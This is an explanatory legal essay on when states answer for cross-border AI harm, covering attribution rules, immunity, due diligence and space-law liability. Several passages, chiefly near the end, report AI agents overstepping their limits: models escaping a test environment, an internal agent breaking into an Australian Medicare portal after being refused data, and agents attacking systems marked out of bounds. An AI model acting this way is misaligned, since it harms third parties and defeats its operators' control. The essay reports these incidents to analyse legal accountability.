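# Holding States Liable for AI Harm: Sovereign Immunity, State Responsibility and the Space Liability Convention

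## What it means to hold a state liable for AI harm

State liability for AI harm is the question of when a government must pay for damage caused by an artificial intelligence system, and how anyone could make it pay. Governments build and buy these systems and shelter the companies that make them, and the systems can hurt people far from the country where they were built or switched on. The answer draws on international law (the rules between states), national statutes that let private people sue governments, and a few treaties that already oblige states to pay for accidents involving a dangerous technology. The best model among those treaties is the Space Liability Convention of 1972, which covers damage from falling rockets and satellites.

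No treaty does the same for AI. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) finds that lawyers and legislators still discuss AI liability mostly as a matter of national law. Tran also argues that cross-border harm is inherent in the way companies make and supply AI, and expects it to become more frequent and severe.

### Three ways a state can stand behind the harm

A state may develop or use an AI system itself, fund or buy someone else's, or host a private developer.

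A state is the user if, for example, its military cyber unit releases an AI agent that spreads past its target and shuts down a hospital network in a third country. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task through many actions of its own, such as running code and logging in to other computers. The state is the customer if the same accident happens after its interior ministry hires a private contractor, whose staff build the agent and run it from the contractor's offices. There is a real, though small, case of the state as host. Tran recounts how an Australian regional mayor considered suing OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, after the chatbot falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. The claim, which did not go ahead, would have been against the company, with the United States as its host state.

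A claimant's position depends on which of these roles the state holds. When soldiers run the agent, the state has clearly acted, and the dispute is over whether it broke a rule. With the contractor, the claimant has to show that a private firm's conduct counts as the government's. The chatbot company's conduct almost certainly does not, so the only possible complaint against the host state is that it failed to supervise. One government can hold several roles at once, for instance by buying from a company on its own soil.

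Space law removes most of these differences. The Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects defines a "launching State" as one that launches an object, procures its launch, or whose territory or facility is used for the launch. The user, customer and host therefore all owe compensation for damage on the ground.

### Responsibility and liability

In international law, responsibility and liability are separate routes to compensation, although the words mean much the same in ordinary English. A claimant needs to know which route is available.

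State responsibility arises when a state breaks a rule of international law. States and courts now use the Articles on State Responsibility as the main statement of the subject. They were written by the International Law Commission (2001), the UN's expert body for drafting and codifying international law. Under Article 2, the conduct must be attributable to the state, meaning that the law treats it as the state's own act, and it must breach one of the state's international obligations. Inaction can count as conduct, so a government that fails to stop something it had a duty to stop may meet both conditions. The state must then end the breach and make full reparation by restoring what the victim lost, paying compensation, or formally acknowledging the wrong.

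The Articles do not list the obligations that a state might breach. The Commission called those obligations primary rules and left them to treaties and custom. The Articles cover only secondary rules, which determine whether a breach has occurred and what follows from it. So the owners of the hospital network, or rather their government, cannot win on the Articles alone. They must also identify a primary rule, such as the ban on the use of force, and show that the runaway agent broke it.

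Liability here means a duty to pay for damage even if nobody broke a rule. The Commission deliberately kept it out of the Articles. Its commentary gives the example of a state that lawfully takes private property for a public purpose and owes compensation. The duty to compensate is itself a primary rule, and the state incurs responsibility only if it refuses to pay.

Under the Space Liability Convention, a state can be liable for harm caused by a lawful activity. Launching a satellite is legal, but if a piece of it lands on a farmhouse, the launching state must pay for the damage, and no one needs to prove it was careless. Lawyers call this absolute liability, because the defendant has almost no defences. Strict liability also doesn't require proof of carelessness, but it allows the defendant more defences. Under fault-based liability, the claimant must prove carelessness. The Convention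 uses fault-based liability for damage in space. According to UNOOSA, the UN's office for outer space affairs, a launching state pays for such damage only if it was at fault.

The International Law Commission spent nearly thirty years on whether states owe compensation for harm from lawful activities without a special treaty. Pemmaraju (2023), who led the last stage of the work as special rapporteur, the member who drafts the proposals on a topic, describes it in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*. The Commission made "acts not prohibited by international law" a separate topic on its agenda in 1978 because Roberto Ago, who had designed its project on state responsibility, thought that payment for the risks of lawful activities such as space flight and nuclear power rested on an entirely different basis from responsibility for wrongful acts.

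Julio Barbosa, who took over the topic in 1985, at first wanted the state where the dangerous activity took place to pay without proof of fault. Critics objected that the state should not have to pay for a lawful activity. By the mid-1990s Barbosa had moved the no-fault liability to the operator, leaving the state liable only for its own lack of due diligence, meaning a failure to take the measures a reasonable state would take. Developing countries also worried that a government hosting a foreign company's plant might have no real control over the risk and no means of knowing about it. The prominent example was the Bhopal disaster in India, where gas escaped from a plant controlled and managed by Union Carbide, a company headquartered in the United States.

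The work ended in two texts, a set of articles on prevention in 2001 and a set of principles on allocating loss in 2006. The UN General Assembly took note of both but did not adopt either as a treaty. Pemmaraju explains that the duty of due diligence is an obligation of conduct, so a state that complies with it is not responsible even if harm still crosses its border.

This leaves a gap for AI. Suppose a host government licensed, tested and inspected sensibly, but a local company's system still wrecks the neighbouring country's payment network. The host has breached no obligation, so without a treaty it owes nothing. The Bhopal worry also applies to AI. Tran imagines a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open model from a US company and gives out bad health advice. There are two host states in this example. The state where the patients live may know as little about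 how the model works as India did about the plant. The state where the model comes from could hardly claim that it lacked the money to regulate, though it might claim ignorance.

### Immunity and the absence of a duty

A claimant can have a strong legal case against a state but no court that can hear it. Under state immunity, one state's courts may not try another state, subject to exceptions, chiefly for commercial dealings. A court that grants immunity does so without deciding whether the defendant acted lawfully.

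The leading judgment on this is *Jurisdictional Immunities of the State* (2012), which arose from German acts in the Second World War. German forces killed civilians in occupied Italy, including 203 in one set of reprisals on 29 June 1944, and deported others to forced labour. Decades later, Italian courts let victims and their families sue Germany, and Germany took Italy to the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court. The court held that Italy had to respect Germany's immunity, even though Germany had admitted at every stage that the acts were illegal.

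The Court reasoned that immunity comes from the sovereign equality of states, under which no state sits in judgment on another. Immunity is also procedural. It determines whether a court may hear a case, not whether the conduct was lawful, so a court must decide on immunity before it can rule on legality. According to the International Crimes Database's entry on *Jurisdictional Immunities of the State*, the Court also refused to accept that any shortcomings in Germany's payments to victims entitled the Italian judges to set the immunity aside.

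The victims did no better in The Hague. Italy had filed a counter-claim about the reparation it said Germany still owed them, but the judges dismissed it in 2010 as outside their jurisdiction, according to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 3 February 2012* (2012). So an admitted wrong went before two sets of courts without producing an enforceable order to pay. The case is relevant to anyone planning a claim over a military AI system.

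The Australian mayor would have the opposite problem. Even if the United States waived its immunity and sent lawyers to an Australian court, the mayor would still need to name a duty it had breached, and hosting a company whose chatbot invents a scandal is not obviously a breach of any duty. Both problems leave victims without compensation, but they need different solutions. A waiver, a statute or a different court may be enough to overcome immunity, but if no duty exists, states have to create one, usually by treaty when the harm crosses borders.

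### The judgment-proof problem

A claimant who wins may still find that the loser cannot pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), the standard economic treatment of this, calls a party judgment proof when it cannot pay in full what it legally owes. It mainly examines how this affects the party's behaviour beforehand. Someone with $30,000 to lose will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability.

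A firm worth $10 million might sell a product with a 1% chance of causing $100 million of harm, which is an expected harm of $1 million. A $0.5 million precaution that removes the risk would be worth buying, since it costs half as much as the expected harm it prevents. But the firm can lose at most $10 million, so its expected payment is only $0.1 million, and it saves money by skipping the precaution. It would buy the precaution only if it had at least $50 million to lose.

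In Shavell's model, *x* is the cost of care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident given that care, *L* the loss, and *y* the injurer's assets. The socially best level of care minimises *x + p(x)L*. An injurer who must pay for every accident and cares only about expected cost minimises *x + p(x)y* instead. Because *y* is smaller than *L*, the injurer spends too little on care and may also take up an activity it should have avoided. Shavell's example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

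Limited assets weaken fault-based liability less than strict liability. If the same $0.5 million precaution instead cut the risk from 1% to 0.4%, it would prevent $0.6 million of expected harm and still be worth buying. Under strict liability, the firm gains from the precaution only through the smaller chance of losing its assets, so it will buy it only if those assets exceed about $83 million. Under a fault rule, a firm that takes the precaution owes nothing, so it will buy it once it has $50 million to lose. This gives treaty drafters a reason to hesitate before choosing absolute liability over a due-diligence standard, at least where the defendant will never pay for the full harm.

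Shavell considers several remedies: compulsory insurance, minimum asset requirements, direct safety regulation, criminal penalties, and extending liability to another party that has money and some control over the injurer. The last remedy leads to governments. An AI company whose system could do more damage than the company is worth is judgment proof in this sense, and the state that hosts it or buys from it is the obvious party with more money.

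A state can have plenty of money and still not pay for the harm it causes, because there may be no one able to make it pay. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, criticize economists for using "judgment proof" and "disappearing defendant" as synonyms, and propose separating defendants who cannot pay from defendants whom nobody catches. A state fits neither description very well, since it has money and is easy to find. If a wealthy government took the firm's place and its victims had a one in ten chance of collecting the $100 million, its expected payment would be 1% of 10% of $100 million. That is again $0.1 million, so the government too would skip the $0.5 million precaution. Shavell's remedies are also harder to apply to a state, since most of them assume a government above the injurer that can require insurance or imprison people.

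Competition adds to the problem. Tran describes an international order increasingly shaped by arms-race dynamics. Suppose that the precaution also causes a delay, and that the government values the lead it would lose over a rival at $2 million. If the rival gains whatever the government loses, the world is no poorer for the delay, and the precaution is still worth taking. But the government now sees a cost of $2.5 million, so an expected payment of $1 million would not persuade it to take the precaution, even if its victims were certain to collect. Some of those victims live abroad and get nothing from the lead. Whether governments weigh money as firms do is disputed.

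### The questions a claim has to answer

A claim against a state can fail at any of five points, and strength at one does not make up for weakness at another. The hospital that lost its network to a military agent would have to work through them in this order:

1. Whose act was it? The hospital's side must trace the damage to the agent and the agent to the state. With a contractor in between, or a private company acting for itself, this may be where the claim ends.
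2. Which duty applies? Either the state broke an obligation, or some treaty obliges it to pay without a breach. For AI the treaty is missing, so the claimant has to find an obligation and prove the breach.
3. Which court can hear the case? The hospital's own national courts run into immunity, and an international court needs the consent of the state that it is to judge. Judges take this question before the other four, so the hospital may lose here without anyone having looked at the facts.
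4. How much does the state owe? Cancelled operations and replacement computers have a price. Deaths that a working network might have prevented are much harder to prove, let alone to value.
5. Who can collect? State property has its own immunity from seizure, which is separate from immunity from suit and stronger. And if the hospital's government brought the claim, the money goes to that government, and the hospital and its patients depend on it to pass the money on.

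## Deciding whether the harmful act counts as the state's own

According to the International Law Commission, an act of the state always involves some action or omission by a human being or a group. The hospital that lost its network to a military agent therefore has to show who was behind the agent, and that those people were acting for the state. The Articles on State Responsibility contain several tests for this, and a claimant would begin with the ones that need the least evidence.

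### State organs and bodies with public powers

Under Article 4, whatever a state organ does in its official capacity is an act of the state. Armies are the clearest example. Zigane, in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, readily attributes AI-assisted attacks by the Israeli, Russian and Ukrainian armed forces to those states. If the hospital can show that a member of the cyber unit released the agent while on duty, it does not need to find out who gave the order, or whether anyone did. The Commission also treats the state as a single unit, so it does not matter if domestic law makes each ministry a separate legal person, as it does in many countries.

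Article 5 covers bodies outside the state apparatus that national law empowers to use governmental authority, such as a security firm that runs a prison. The claimant has to produce the law that granted the power and show that the body was using it at the time.

A government laboratory could fall under Article 4 or Article 5. If it is a department of the defence ministry, it is an organ, and even its commercial sales are acts of the state. If it is a separate public corporation, its conduct counts as the state's under Article 5 when it screens visa applicants for the interior ministry, but probably not when it sells crop forecasts to farmers.

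Article 7 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) attributes the official conduct of an organ or an empowered body to the state even if it exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. The law of war has a similar rule. The Commission's commentary, reproduced in the ICRC's *International Law Commission Report*, cites a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do. A colonel who releases the agent against the general staff's orders has therefore still acted for the state.

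### Private companies and the control tests

A private company's conduct does not normally count as a state's own. Article 8 makes an exception where the company was in fact acting on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control, when it committed the act. Ryngaert, writing in the *Utrecht Journal of International and European Law*, regards the rule as largely customary law, which binds states without a treaty. Kubo Mačák, who has applied it to cyber operations, reads instructions, direction and control as three separate tests. On that reading, a single written order can be enough to attribute the act to the state, and a claimant who cannot find one has to prove direction or control.

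International courts have disagreed about how much control is enough. *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) concerned the contras, a rebel force that the United States had financed, trained and equipped to fight the Nicaraguan government. The International Court of Justice held that this support did not make the contras' abuses of civilians American acts. Attribution required proof that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. The Court applied the same test in *Bosnian Genocide* (2007). Serbia had given the Bosnian Serb army money and weapons, but the Court did not attribute the Srebrenica massacre to Serbia, because nobody had proved that Serbia directed or controlled that operation. It did hold that Serbia had broken a separate duty to prevent genocide.

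The appeals judges of the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set a lower bar in *Tadić* (1999), holding that a state's "overall control" of an organised armed group was enough. The state had to do more than fund and equip the group, for instance by helping to plan its military activity, but it did not have to order the particular crime. The judges were deciding whether the war in Bosnia was international, which affected the crimes they could try. In 2007 the International Court of Justice declined to use their test for state responsibility, saying it stretched the connection between the state and the conduct too far.

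To prove effective control, a claimant needs evidence that the state ordered, approved or supervised the operation that did the damage. Overall control can rest on a relationship over months involving, for example, liaison officers and joint planning. Zigane prefers overall control for armed groups that use AI, because opaque algorithms and weakening human control make it extremely difficult to prove that a state directed a particular violation. That is a fair point about evidence, but a claimant before the International Court of Justice still has to prove effective control. National judges are less predictable, and Ryngaert describes two Dutch decisions from 2019 that interpreted the control standard in novel ways.

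If a private lab with a defence contract hands over a finished system and the army runs it, the army's use is attributable to the state under Article 4, and the contractor's status hardly matters. Its status does matter if the lab causes the damage itself, for example by testing an agent that escapes. Paying for the work and inspecting its progress would not amount to effective control of the test. They might not satisfy *Tadić* either, since the judges relaxed the test for groups organised on military lines but still required specific instructions for other private people. The hospital should therefore look for a task order telling the lab to run that agent on that network, which would be an instruction, since a contract to deliver a product by March would not be enough.

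A private lab acting alone falls outside all these tests. In the summer of 2026, AI models that OpenAI was evaluating broke out of a test environment and into other companies' systems, which Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes as something OpenAI had tried to prevent. If the models had broken into a foreign ministry instead, the ministry's government could not have pointed to any state instruction or control. Regulating or taxing a company does not make its conduct the state's. Space law is different, because a state bears international responsibility for its national activities in space even when private companies carry them out.

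Under Article 11, a state also becomes responsible for private conduct that it acknowledges and adopts as its own. The usual example is the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in 1979. The militants who stormed the building were not acting for Iran at first, and Iran's initial fault was failing to protect the embassy. Once Iran's leaders had endorsed the occupation and decided to maintain it, the International Court of Justice treated it as an act of the state. If a local company's agent crippled a rival's port, a minister who merely welcomed the news would probably not have gone far enough to make the state responsible, but a government that claimed the attack and ordered the company to keep the port closed would have.

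### The US programme for private cyber operations

A programme that President Trump ordered in August 2026 raises the question of when a company's act becomes the state's. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a presidential memorandum, lets vetted US companies, under contract to the Department of Justice or the Department of Homeland Security, break into and disrupt the computer systems of foreign criminal groups. The companies can propose targets, using threat information from their customers. Two directors, one from each department, oversee the programme and must review every operation and give the company written approval and direction before it acts. From then on the work is "exclusively conducted on behalf of and under the supervision of the Federal Government".

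A company acts for itself while it collects information and drafts a proposal. Once it has written approval, it acts on instructions, and Article 8 attributes the operation to the United States. The programme probably also meets the *Nicaragua* test, because the government supervises individual operations. The memorandum uses this control to protect the companies from prosecution under the US anti-hacking statute, which would otherwise forbid much of the work, but the same wording strengthens a foreign victim's case on attribution. A company's other defensive work, which the memorandum leaves outside the programme, remains its own conduct.

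The position is less clear when a company exceeds its approval. If the programme gives companies governmental powers by law, they come under Article 5, and Article 7 makes the state responsible even when they exceed their authority. If they come only under Article 8, Article 7 does not apply, because it covers only organs and empowered bodies. Under the Commission's commentary on Article 8, the test is whether the unauthorised conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. If the state had effective control of the operation, it remains responsible even if the company ignored particular instructions.

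A foreign victim may never see the approval. Part of the procedure is in a classified annex, and the memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States. A company that discovers it has strayed must stop and notify the programme's managers, but the memorandum's examples all involve American people and systems. The departments may require a bond of at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaks its contract, but the memorandum does not direct any of that money to a foreign hospital. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* says the policy lacks key details. Officials had 60 days to write the operating procedures.

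The programme could also lead to an attack on another government. Officials must assume that a foreign group is neither part of a foreign government nor operated wholly at its direction, unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. If they are wrong, a company acting for the United States has attacked an organ of another state. The assumption would not help the United States before an international court, because under Article 3 of the Articles a state cannot excuse a breach by showing that it followed its own law.

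### An AI agent that exceeds its instructions

Just Security points out that the memorandum does not rule out AI agents. Suppose a company in the programme sends an agent, with written approval, into a fraud gang's servers, and the agent carries on into the hospital's network. Nobody approved the hospital as a target, and perhaps nobody at the company knew the agent had gone there. Because the agent departed from its orders, the damage might not be attributable to the state.

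The legal scholar Jaemin Lee thinks that whether an AI system's harmful act counts as the state's own depends on what AI turns out to be. *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024), Rohit Gupta's post on the law blog Verfassungsblog, describes Lee's view. Lee argues that as AI systems become more autonomous, they may escape human control so completely that there is a case for treating them as legal persons. It would then be problematic to hold the creator or owner responsible for something it neither knew about nor controlled.

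The usual answer is to look at the people who chose to use the system. Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, sorts the cases by degree of human control. If a soldier uses image recognition as an aid while looking at the target, the soldier's conduct supports attribution. If an air-defence system fires by itself once switched on, the relevant conduct is the decision to deploy it and the limits people set for it. In cases between these two, an officer may have formal power to reject the system's recommendations but no time or information to judge them, and Boutin would then look to the officials who adopted the system. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, reaches a similar result through the commander, who is always responsible for authorising the use of a weapon lawfully. Governments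 negotiating in the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons took a similar position in 2022, when they reaffirmed that a state is responsible for its wrongful acts involving such weapons.

Gupta accepts the result but objects to Boutin's reasoning, which requires human conduct to have caused or contributed to the breach. He and Pacholska both argue that attribution does not depend on factual causation. The International Law Commission's position is somewhere between these views, since its commentary requires the event to be "sufficiently connected" to conduct attributable to the state. Launching the agent at a live network seems to be enough of a connection, even if no one can explain why the agent moved on to the hospital. Causation still matters later, because the state owes reparation only for injury that its wrongful act caused.

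Harm done by a military's own agent therefore still counts as the state's act, because the unit that released the agent is a state organ, and the agent's failure to follow instructions does not cancel the unit's decision to release it. For the contractor, the outcome depends on Article 8, and no international court has yet ruled on an AI agent that strayed. The contractor can plausibly argue that the detour was incidental to the mission, but that argument would make the United States responsible.

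Lee's doubt is strongest for a future system that rewrites its own operating rules and that nobody can call off. Pacholska calls such systems fully autonomous weapons and notes that none exist. She would still attribute their harm to the state through the commander, but she thinks it may be unfair to make a commander face discipline or trial so that the state can be held responsible for a weapon that passed its legal review and then malfunctioned. She proposes treating the weapon as an agent of the state, on the same footing as a state organ. She borrows the idea from a 1949 opinion in which the International Court of Justice described an agent of the United Nations as any person through whom the organization acts. The weapon would not become a legal person or bear any blame.

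Pacholska says this is a suggestion about what the law should become. Gupta criticises it for lacking a basis in existing law, since the Articles assume that humans act for states. Boutin raises a similar approach under Article 8 but dislikes it because it encourages people to think of machines as having a will of their own. Gupta reads her as absolving the state in such cases, but Boutin concludes that there is no gap in state responsibility here. None of the three would absolve the deploying state of responsibility today.

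### Fault, and duties before the system is used

The law of state responsibility has no general requirement that the hospital prove carelessness or bad intent. The International Law Commission left the question of fault to be decided by the obligation at issue. Genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, for example, but a state that promises to enact a uniform law breaks that promise as soon as it fails to enact it, whatever its reasons and even if nobody suffers.

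An act can be the state's own without breaching international law, and this distinction can decide a military AI case. Pacholska imagines a base guarded by an automated gun system that flags people who carry weapons and do not heed warnings. One night, villagers fleeing an armed group run towards the base with machetes for protection, and the system identifies them as attackers. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to check, and orders fire after they confirm the threat. The act is clearly attributable to the state because the commander is a state organ. But Pacholska argues that an honest and reasonable mistake does not breach the rule against attacking civilians. She relies partly on a 2005 award in which the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission looked for evidence that Eritrea intended to target civilians. Other scholars read the rule as objective, which would mean the mistake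 is no defence. In the other version, the system fires without any such check, and the state breaches its duty to verify the target.

A claimant who cannot show that an attack was the state's own act may do better by challenging how the state developed or bought the system. Boutin argues that a state can incur responsibility while it is developing or buying military AI. Attribution is easier at this stage because the people who fund, test and buy a system for a ministry are usually its officials. Under Article 36 of the 1977 protocol, a state must determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Boutin thinks this duty arguably extends to AI systems that are not themselves weapons. She also reads the general duty to respect the law of war as requiring states to build compliance into the design, and to stop or rethink a project that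 cannot comply. A state that buys from a private supplier must ask how the system works and test it, and neither secrecy nor complexity excuses it from doing so.

The villagers' relatives would then need evidence from test reports and purchasing files rather than evidence of the commander's state of mind. A state can breach its duty at this stage without causing any damage, but a claim for compensation requires damage, and the relatives would have to show that better testing would have prevented the shooting. This route also has gaps, because the United States has not ratified the protocol and a duty about means of warfare may not help a hospital whose country is at peace with the state that built the agent.

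### When the evidence stops short of the state

In November 2025 Anthropic, the US company that makes the AI model Claude, reported that a group had used Claude to carry out a sophisticated espionage campaign with minimal human input. Just Security describes the group as China-linked, and Anthropic called it state-sponsored. The accusation came from a private company, which could see what the group's accounts were doing on its service.

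Records of that kind can show what someone asked the model to do, but they are much weaker evidence of who employed that person. "China-linked" could describe an intelligence officer, a contractor with a written order, or a freelance hacker who sells to officials afterwards. The officer's conduct would be China's under Article 4, and the contractor's under Article 8. The freelancer's would not be China's unless the claimant found instructions, control or later adoption. A victim that accepted Anthropic's whole account would still have to find out which of the three it was dealing with. It would also have to identify a duty that China had broken, and international law has no general ban on spying.

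Using AI may make attribution harder. Investigators of older campaigns could study the habits and working hours of a team of hackers, and a campaign that needs few people leaves fewer such traces. But the company that runs the model may hold a detailed record of the operators' instructions, which earlier victims never had. That record exists only if the attackers use a company's service. In August 2026 Taiwan announced an AI-assisted attack on its government and said it suspected China-linked entities. The Israeli company Dream said the agents used in the attack ran on open-source software. If attackers also run a freely downloadable model on their own machines, no outside company has a record of their instructions.

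## Showing that a state failed to control a private AI developer

A private AI company can cause harm abroad even if no official ordered, paid for or approved its actions. The victim's government can then claim that the host state neglected a duty to stop people on its territory from harming other countries. Attribution is simple in such a claim because the omission is the host government's own. The claimant has to prove that the duty exists, that it covers software, and that it required more than the host state did.

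### How the duty to prevent harm grew

One of the founding cases, the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, concerned a privately owned smelter at Trail in British Columbia, Canada, whose fumes drifted over the border and damaged crops and forests in the US state of Washington. In their 1941 award, the arbitrators held that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. They held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct and set limits on how the smelter could operate. The case is a poor guide to cases against an unwilling state, though, because Canada had agreed beforehand that the arbitrators could award compensation.

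The International Court of Justice stated the duty in general terms in *Corfu Channel* (1949), holding that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate the rights of other states. Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and more than forty sailors died. The United Kingdom never proved who laid the mines, but it won because the Court concluded that nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge, and Albania had warned no one. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, derives two conditions from the judgment: the state must know of the potential harm, and there must be a real possibility that reasonable action would prevent or reduce it.

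The judgment also helps a claimant with evidence. The Court said that a state's control over its territory does not by itself prove that it knew what happened there. But that control often keeps the victim from getting direct proof, so the Court let the United Kingdom rely more freely on inference. The Court noted that Albania had kept a close watch on the strait and that its lookouts could have seen minelayers at work.

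The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention set out procedures for meeting this duty. A state must take all appropriate measures to prevent significant cross-border harm, or at least to minimise the risk. It must require authorisation for hazardous activities, base its decision on an assessment of the risk, consult the states likely to be affected, and warn them without delay in an emergency. The articles cover only activities that risk causing harm through their "physical consequences". They clearly cover a chemical plant and might cover an AI system that runs one, but they probably do not cover an AI agent that copies files from a foreign server.

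The Court's advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025 gave the duty much more weight. According to A&O Shearman's *The ICJ and the climate crisis*, the Court held that customary international law obliges every state, including those outside the climate treaties, to prevent significant harm to the climate system, and that the standard of due diligence is stringent. Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* adds that states owe this duty to the international community as a whole, so a state can complain of a breach even if it has suffered no special injury. The Court also said that a state may be responsible for failing to regulate the emissions of private companies. A claim against an AI company's host state would likewise allege a failure to regulate a private company.

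The ICJ's climate opinion is not binding (Simmons & Simmons, *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion*, 2025), and it concerns the environment. Surya Subedi, a law professor at Leeds, nevertheless thinks the Court appears to have raised due diligence from a fairly soft principle to a powerful standard, according to the abstract in International Law Reporter's *Interlinkages between human rights, climate action and due diligence obligations of states* (2026). Whether that standard applies outside environmental law is now a question for the International Law Commission, which took up due diligence as a topic in 2025 and appointed Penelope Ridings as special rapporteur. In her first report, which UNIDIR dates to April 2026, Ridings acknowledged that the legal character of due diligence is unclear. She proposed looking for elements common to all fields, potentially including computer networks.

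Her colleague Mario Oyarzábal is wary of treating environmental law as the template. In *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law* (2026), he suggests separating three ideas that courts have run together. The broad rule against letting one's territory harm others would be the foundation. The duty of prevention, with its threshold of significant harm and its impact assessments, would be the environmental version of that rule. Due diligence would be the standard for judging whether a state complied. He also recalls that several states in the climate proceedings argued for a wider duty that had no significance threshold and extended beyond the environment. A claimant in an AI case would want that wider duty to prevail, since much of the harm software does is not environmental and some of it is small.

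### Whether the duty binds states in cyberspace

UN members have agreed to a voluntary norm that a state should not knowingly let others use its territory for wrongful acts by computer. A group of government experts wrote the norm into a 2015 report and explained it further in 2021. Under the 2021 explanation, a state knows of such an act if it is aware of it or if someone has notified it in good faith. The state is then expected to take reasonable and feasible steps, but it need not monitor everything on its networks.

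France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands have said in published legal statements that due diligence is also an obligation online. They base this on the general duty in *Corfu Channel*, which the Court did not limit to any technology. Israel, New Zealand and the United Kingdom are doubtful, pointing out that governments chose non-binding words and that they see too little state practice to establish a customary rule for cyberspace. The United States, the likely defendant in most claims over AI companies, has not accepted the duty as binding online in its published positions. Australia takes a middle position, saying that a state that knows of a wrongful act coming from its territory, and can end it, "should" take reasonable steps to do so.

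This division affects how a claimant should plead its case, but does not defeat the claim. A government that relies on a special rule for cyberspace has to prove that the rule is custom, despite the contrary views several states have stated. If it pleads the general duty instead, the defendant has to explain why a computer in its territory should be treated differently from a minefield. The general duty's weakness is that it covers acts contrary to the rights of other states, and an accident at a private company may not be such an act, particularly if the victim is another private company.

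### The Medicare portal

An incident in 2026 shows how the duty would apply. OpenAI had set an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending in Australia. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Canberra), the agent found a way to run commands on the portal's server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

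OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. It told Australia on 10 September by emailing an inbox where the public can report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, noticed the email a day later, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard of it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September.

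Nobody has accused the US government of taking part. The Lowy Institute commentary *Hostile acts without intent*, by former Biden White House official Cory Alpert, notes that there is no suggestion that Washington or OpenAI ordered the intrusion. A claim by Australia would therefore have to rest on what the United States failed to do.

The easiest part to show is that the activity was under the state's jurisdiction, since OpenAI is a US company and the agent was its own internal system. If the company had run the agent on servers in a third country, the government there might owe the duty as well, though it would probably have known even less about the agent. Oyarzábal notes that the Commission has not yet decided whether the duty depends on territory.

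Australia would struggle to show foreseeable and significant harm. The International Law Commission's commentary describes significant harm as more than detectable, though it need not be serious. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study by international experts of how the law applies to cyber operations, requires serious adverse consequences. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the impact was "relatively minor" and described the portal as separate from the Medicare system, which the agent had not compromised. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal was a legacy system for aggregated data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or credentials. However, Edison's *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* lists credentials among the material the agent retrieved, and if that is right, the harm would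 be somewhat larger.

Australia could reply that the duty concerns risk. Under the 2001 articles, a small chance of disaster counts as well as a high chance of moderate harm, and an agent that treats a refusal as an obstacle to get around might next break into a power grid. That argument could support a finding of breach, but it would add little to the award, because Australia's loss would still be the cost of an investigation and of repairing an old website. The Articles on State Responsibility also reduce compensation where the injured state's own negligence contributed to the loss, and the Australian government had not noticed the security hole in the portal.

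Showing that the harm was foreseeable is a separate difficulty. In Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, staff of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, write that international law "arguably" obliges states to take care when they allow companies to develop AI agents on their territory. They concede that responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harm and that agents may act unpredictably. Much therefore depends on how specifically the harm must be foreseeable. No one could have predicted an intrusion into that portal on that day, but people in the industry had warned for some time that agents able to run code could damage systems abroad.

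**Actual or expected knowledge.** OpenAI says it did not know of the breach before August, so US officials could not have learned of it from the company before then. The published timeline covers what OpenAI and the Australian government knew, but not when the US government found out. The 2021 UN wording refers to a state being aware or notified, and Australia has no evidence that the US was either in June.

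An injured state would do better to rely on the older idea that a state is responsible for what it ought to have known. Oyarzábal links that idea to the vigilance expected of a good government, and he argues that courts can expect states to know more as technology improves. But the US government did not monitor OpenAI's research systems, and it is hard to prove that a state knew about something it never monitored. A court would have to decide that the failure to monitor was itself careless.

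The answer may be different for the next victim, because governments that host companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can no longer plausibly say they had no warning. After its models broke out of their test environment in July, OpenAI told dozens of third parties about unwanted activity. In August, Alpert writes, Anthropic caught its own agents attacking outside systems for hours after its logs had shown the target was out of bounds.

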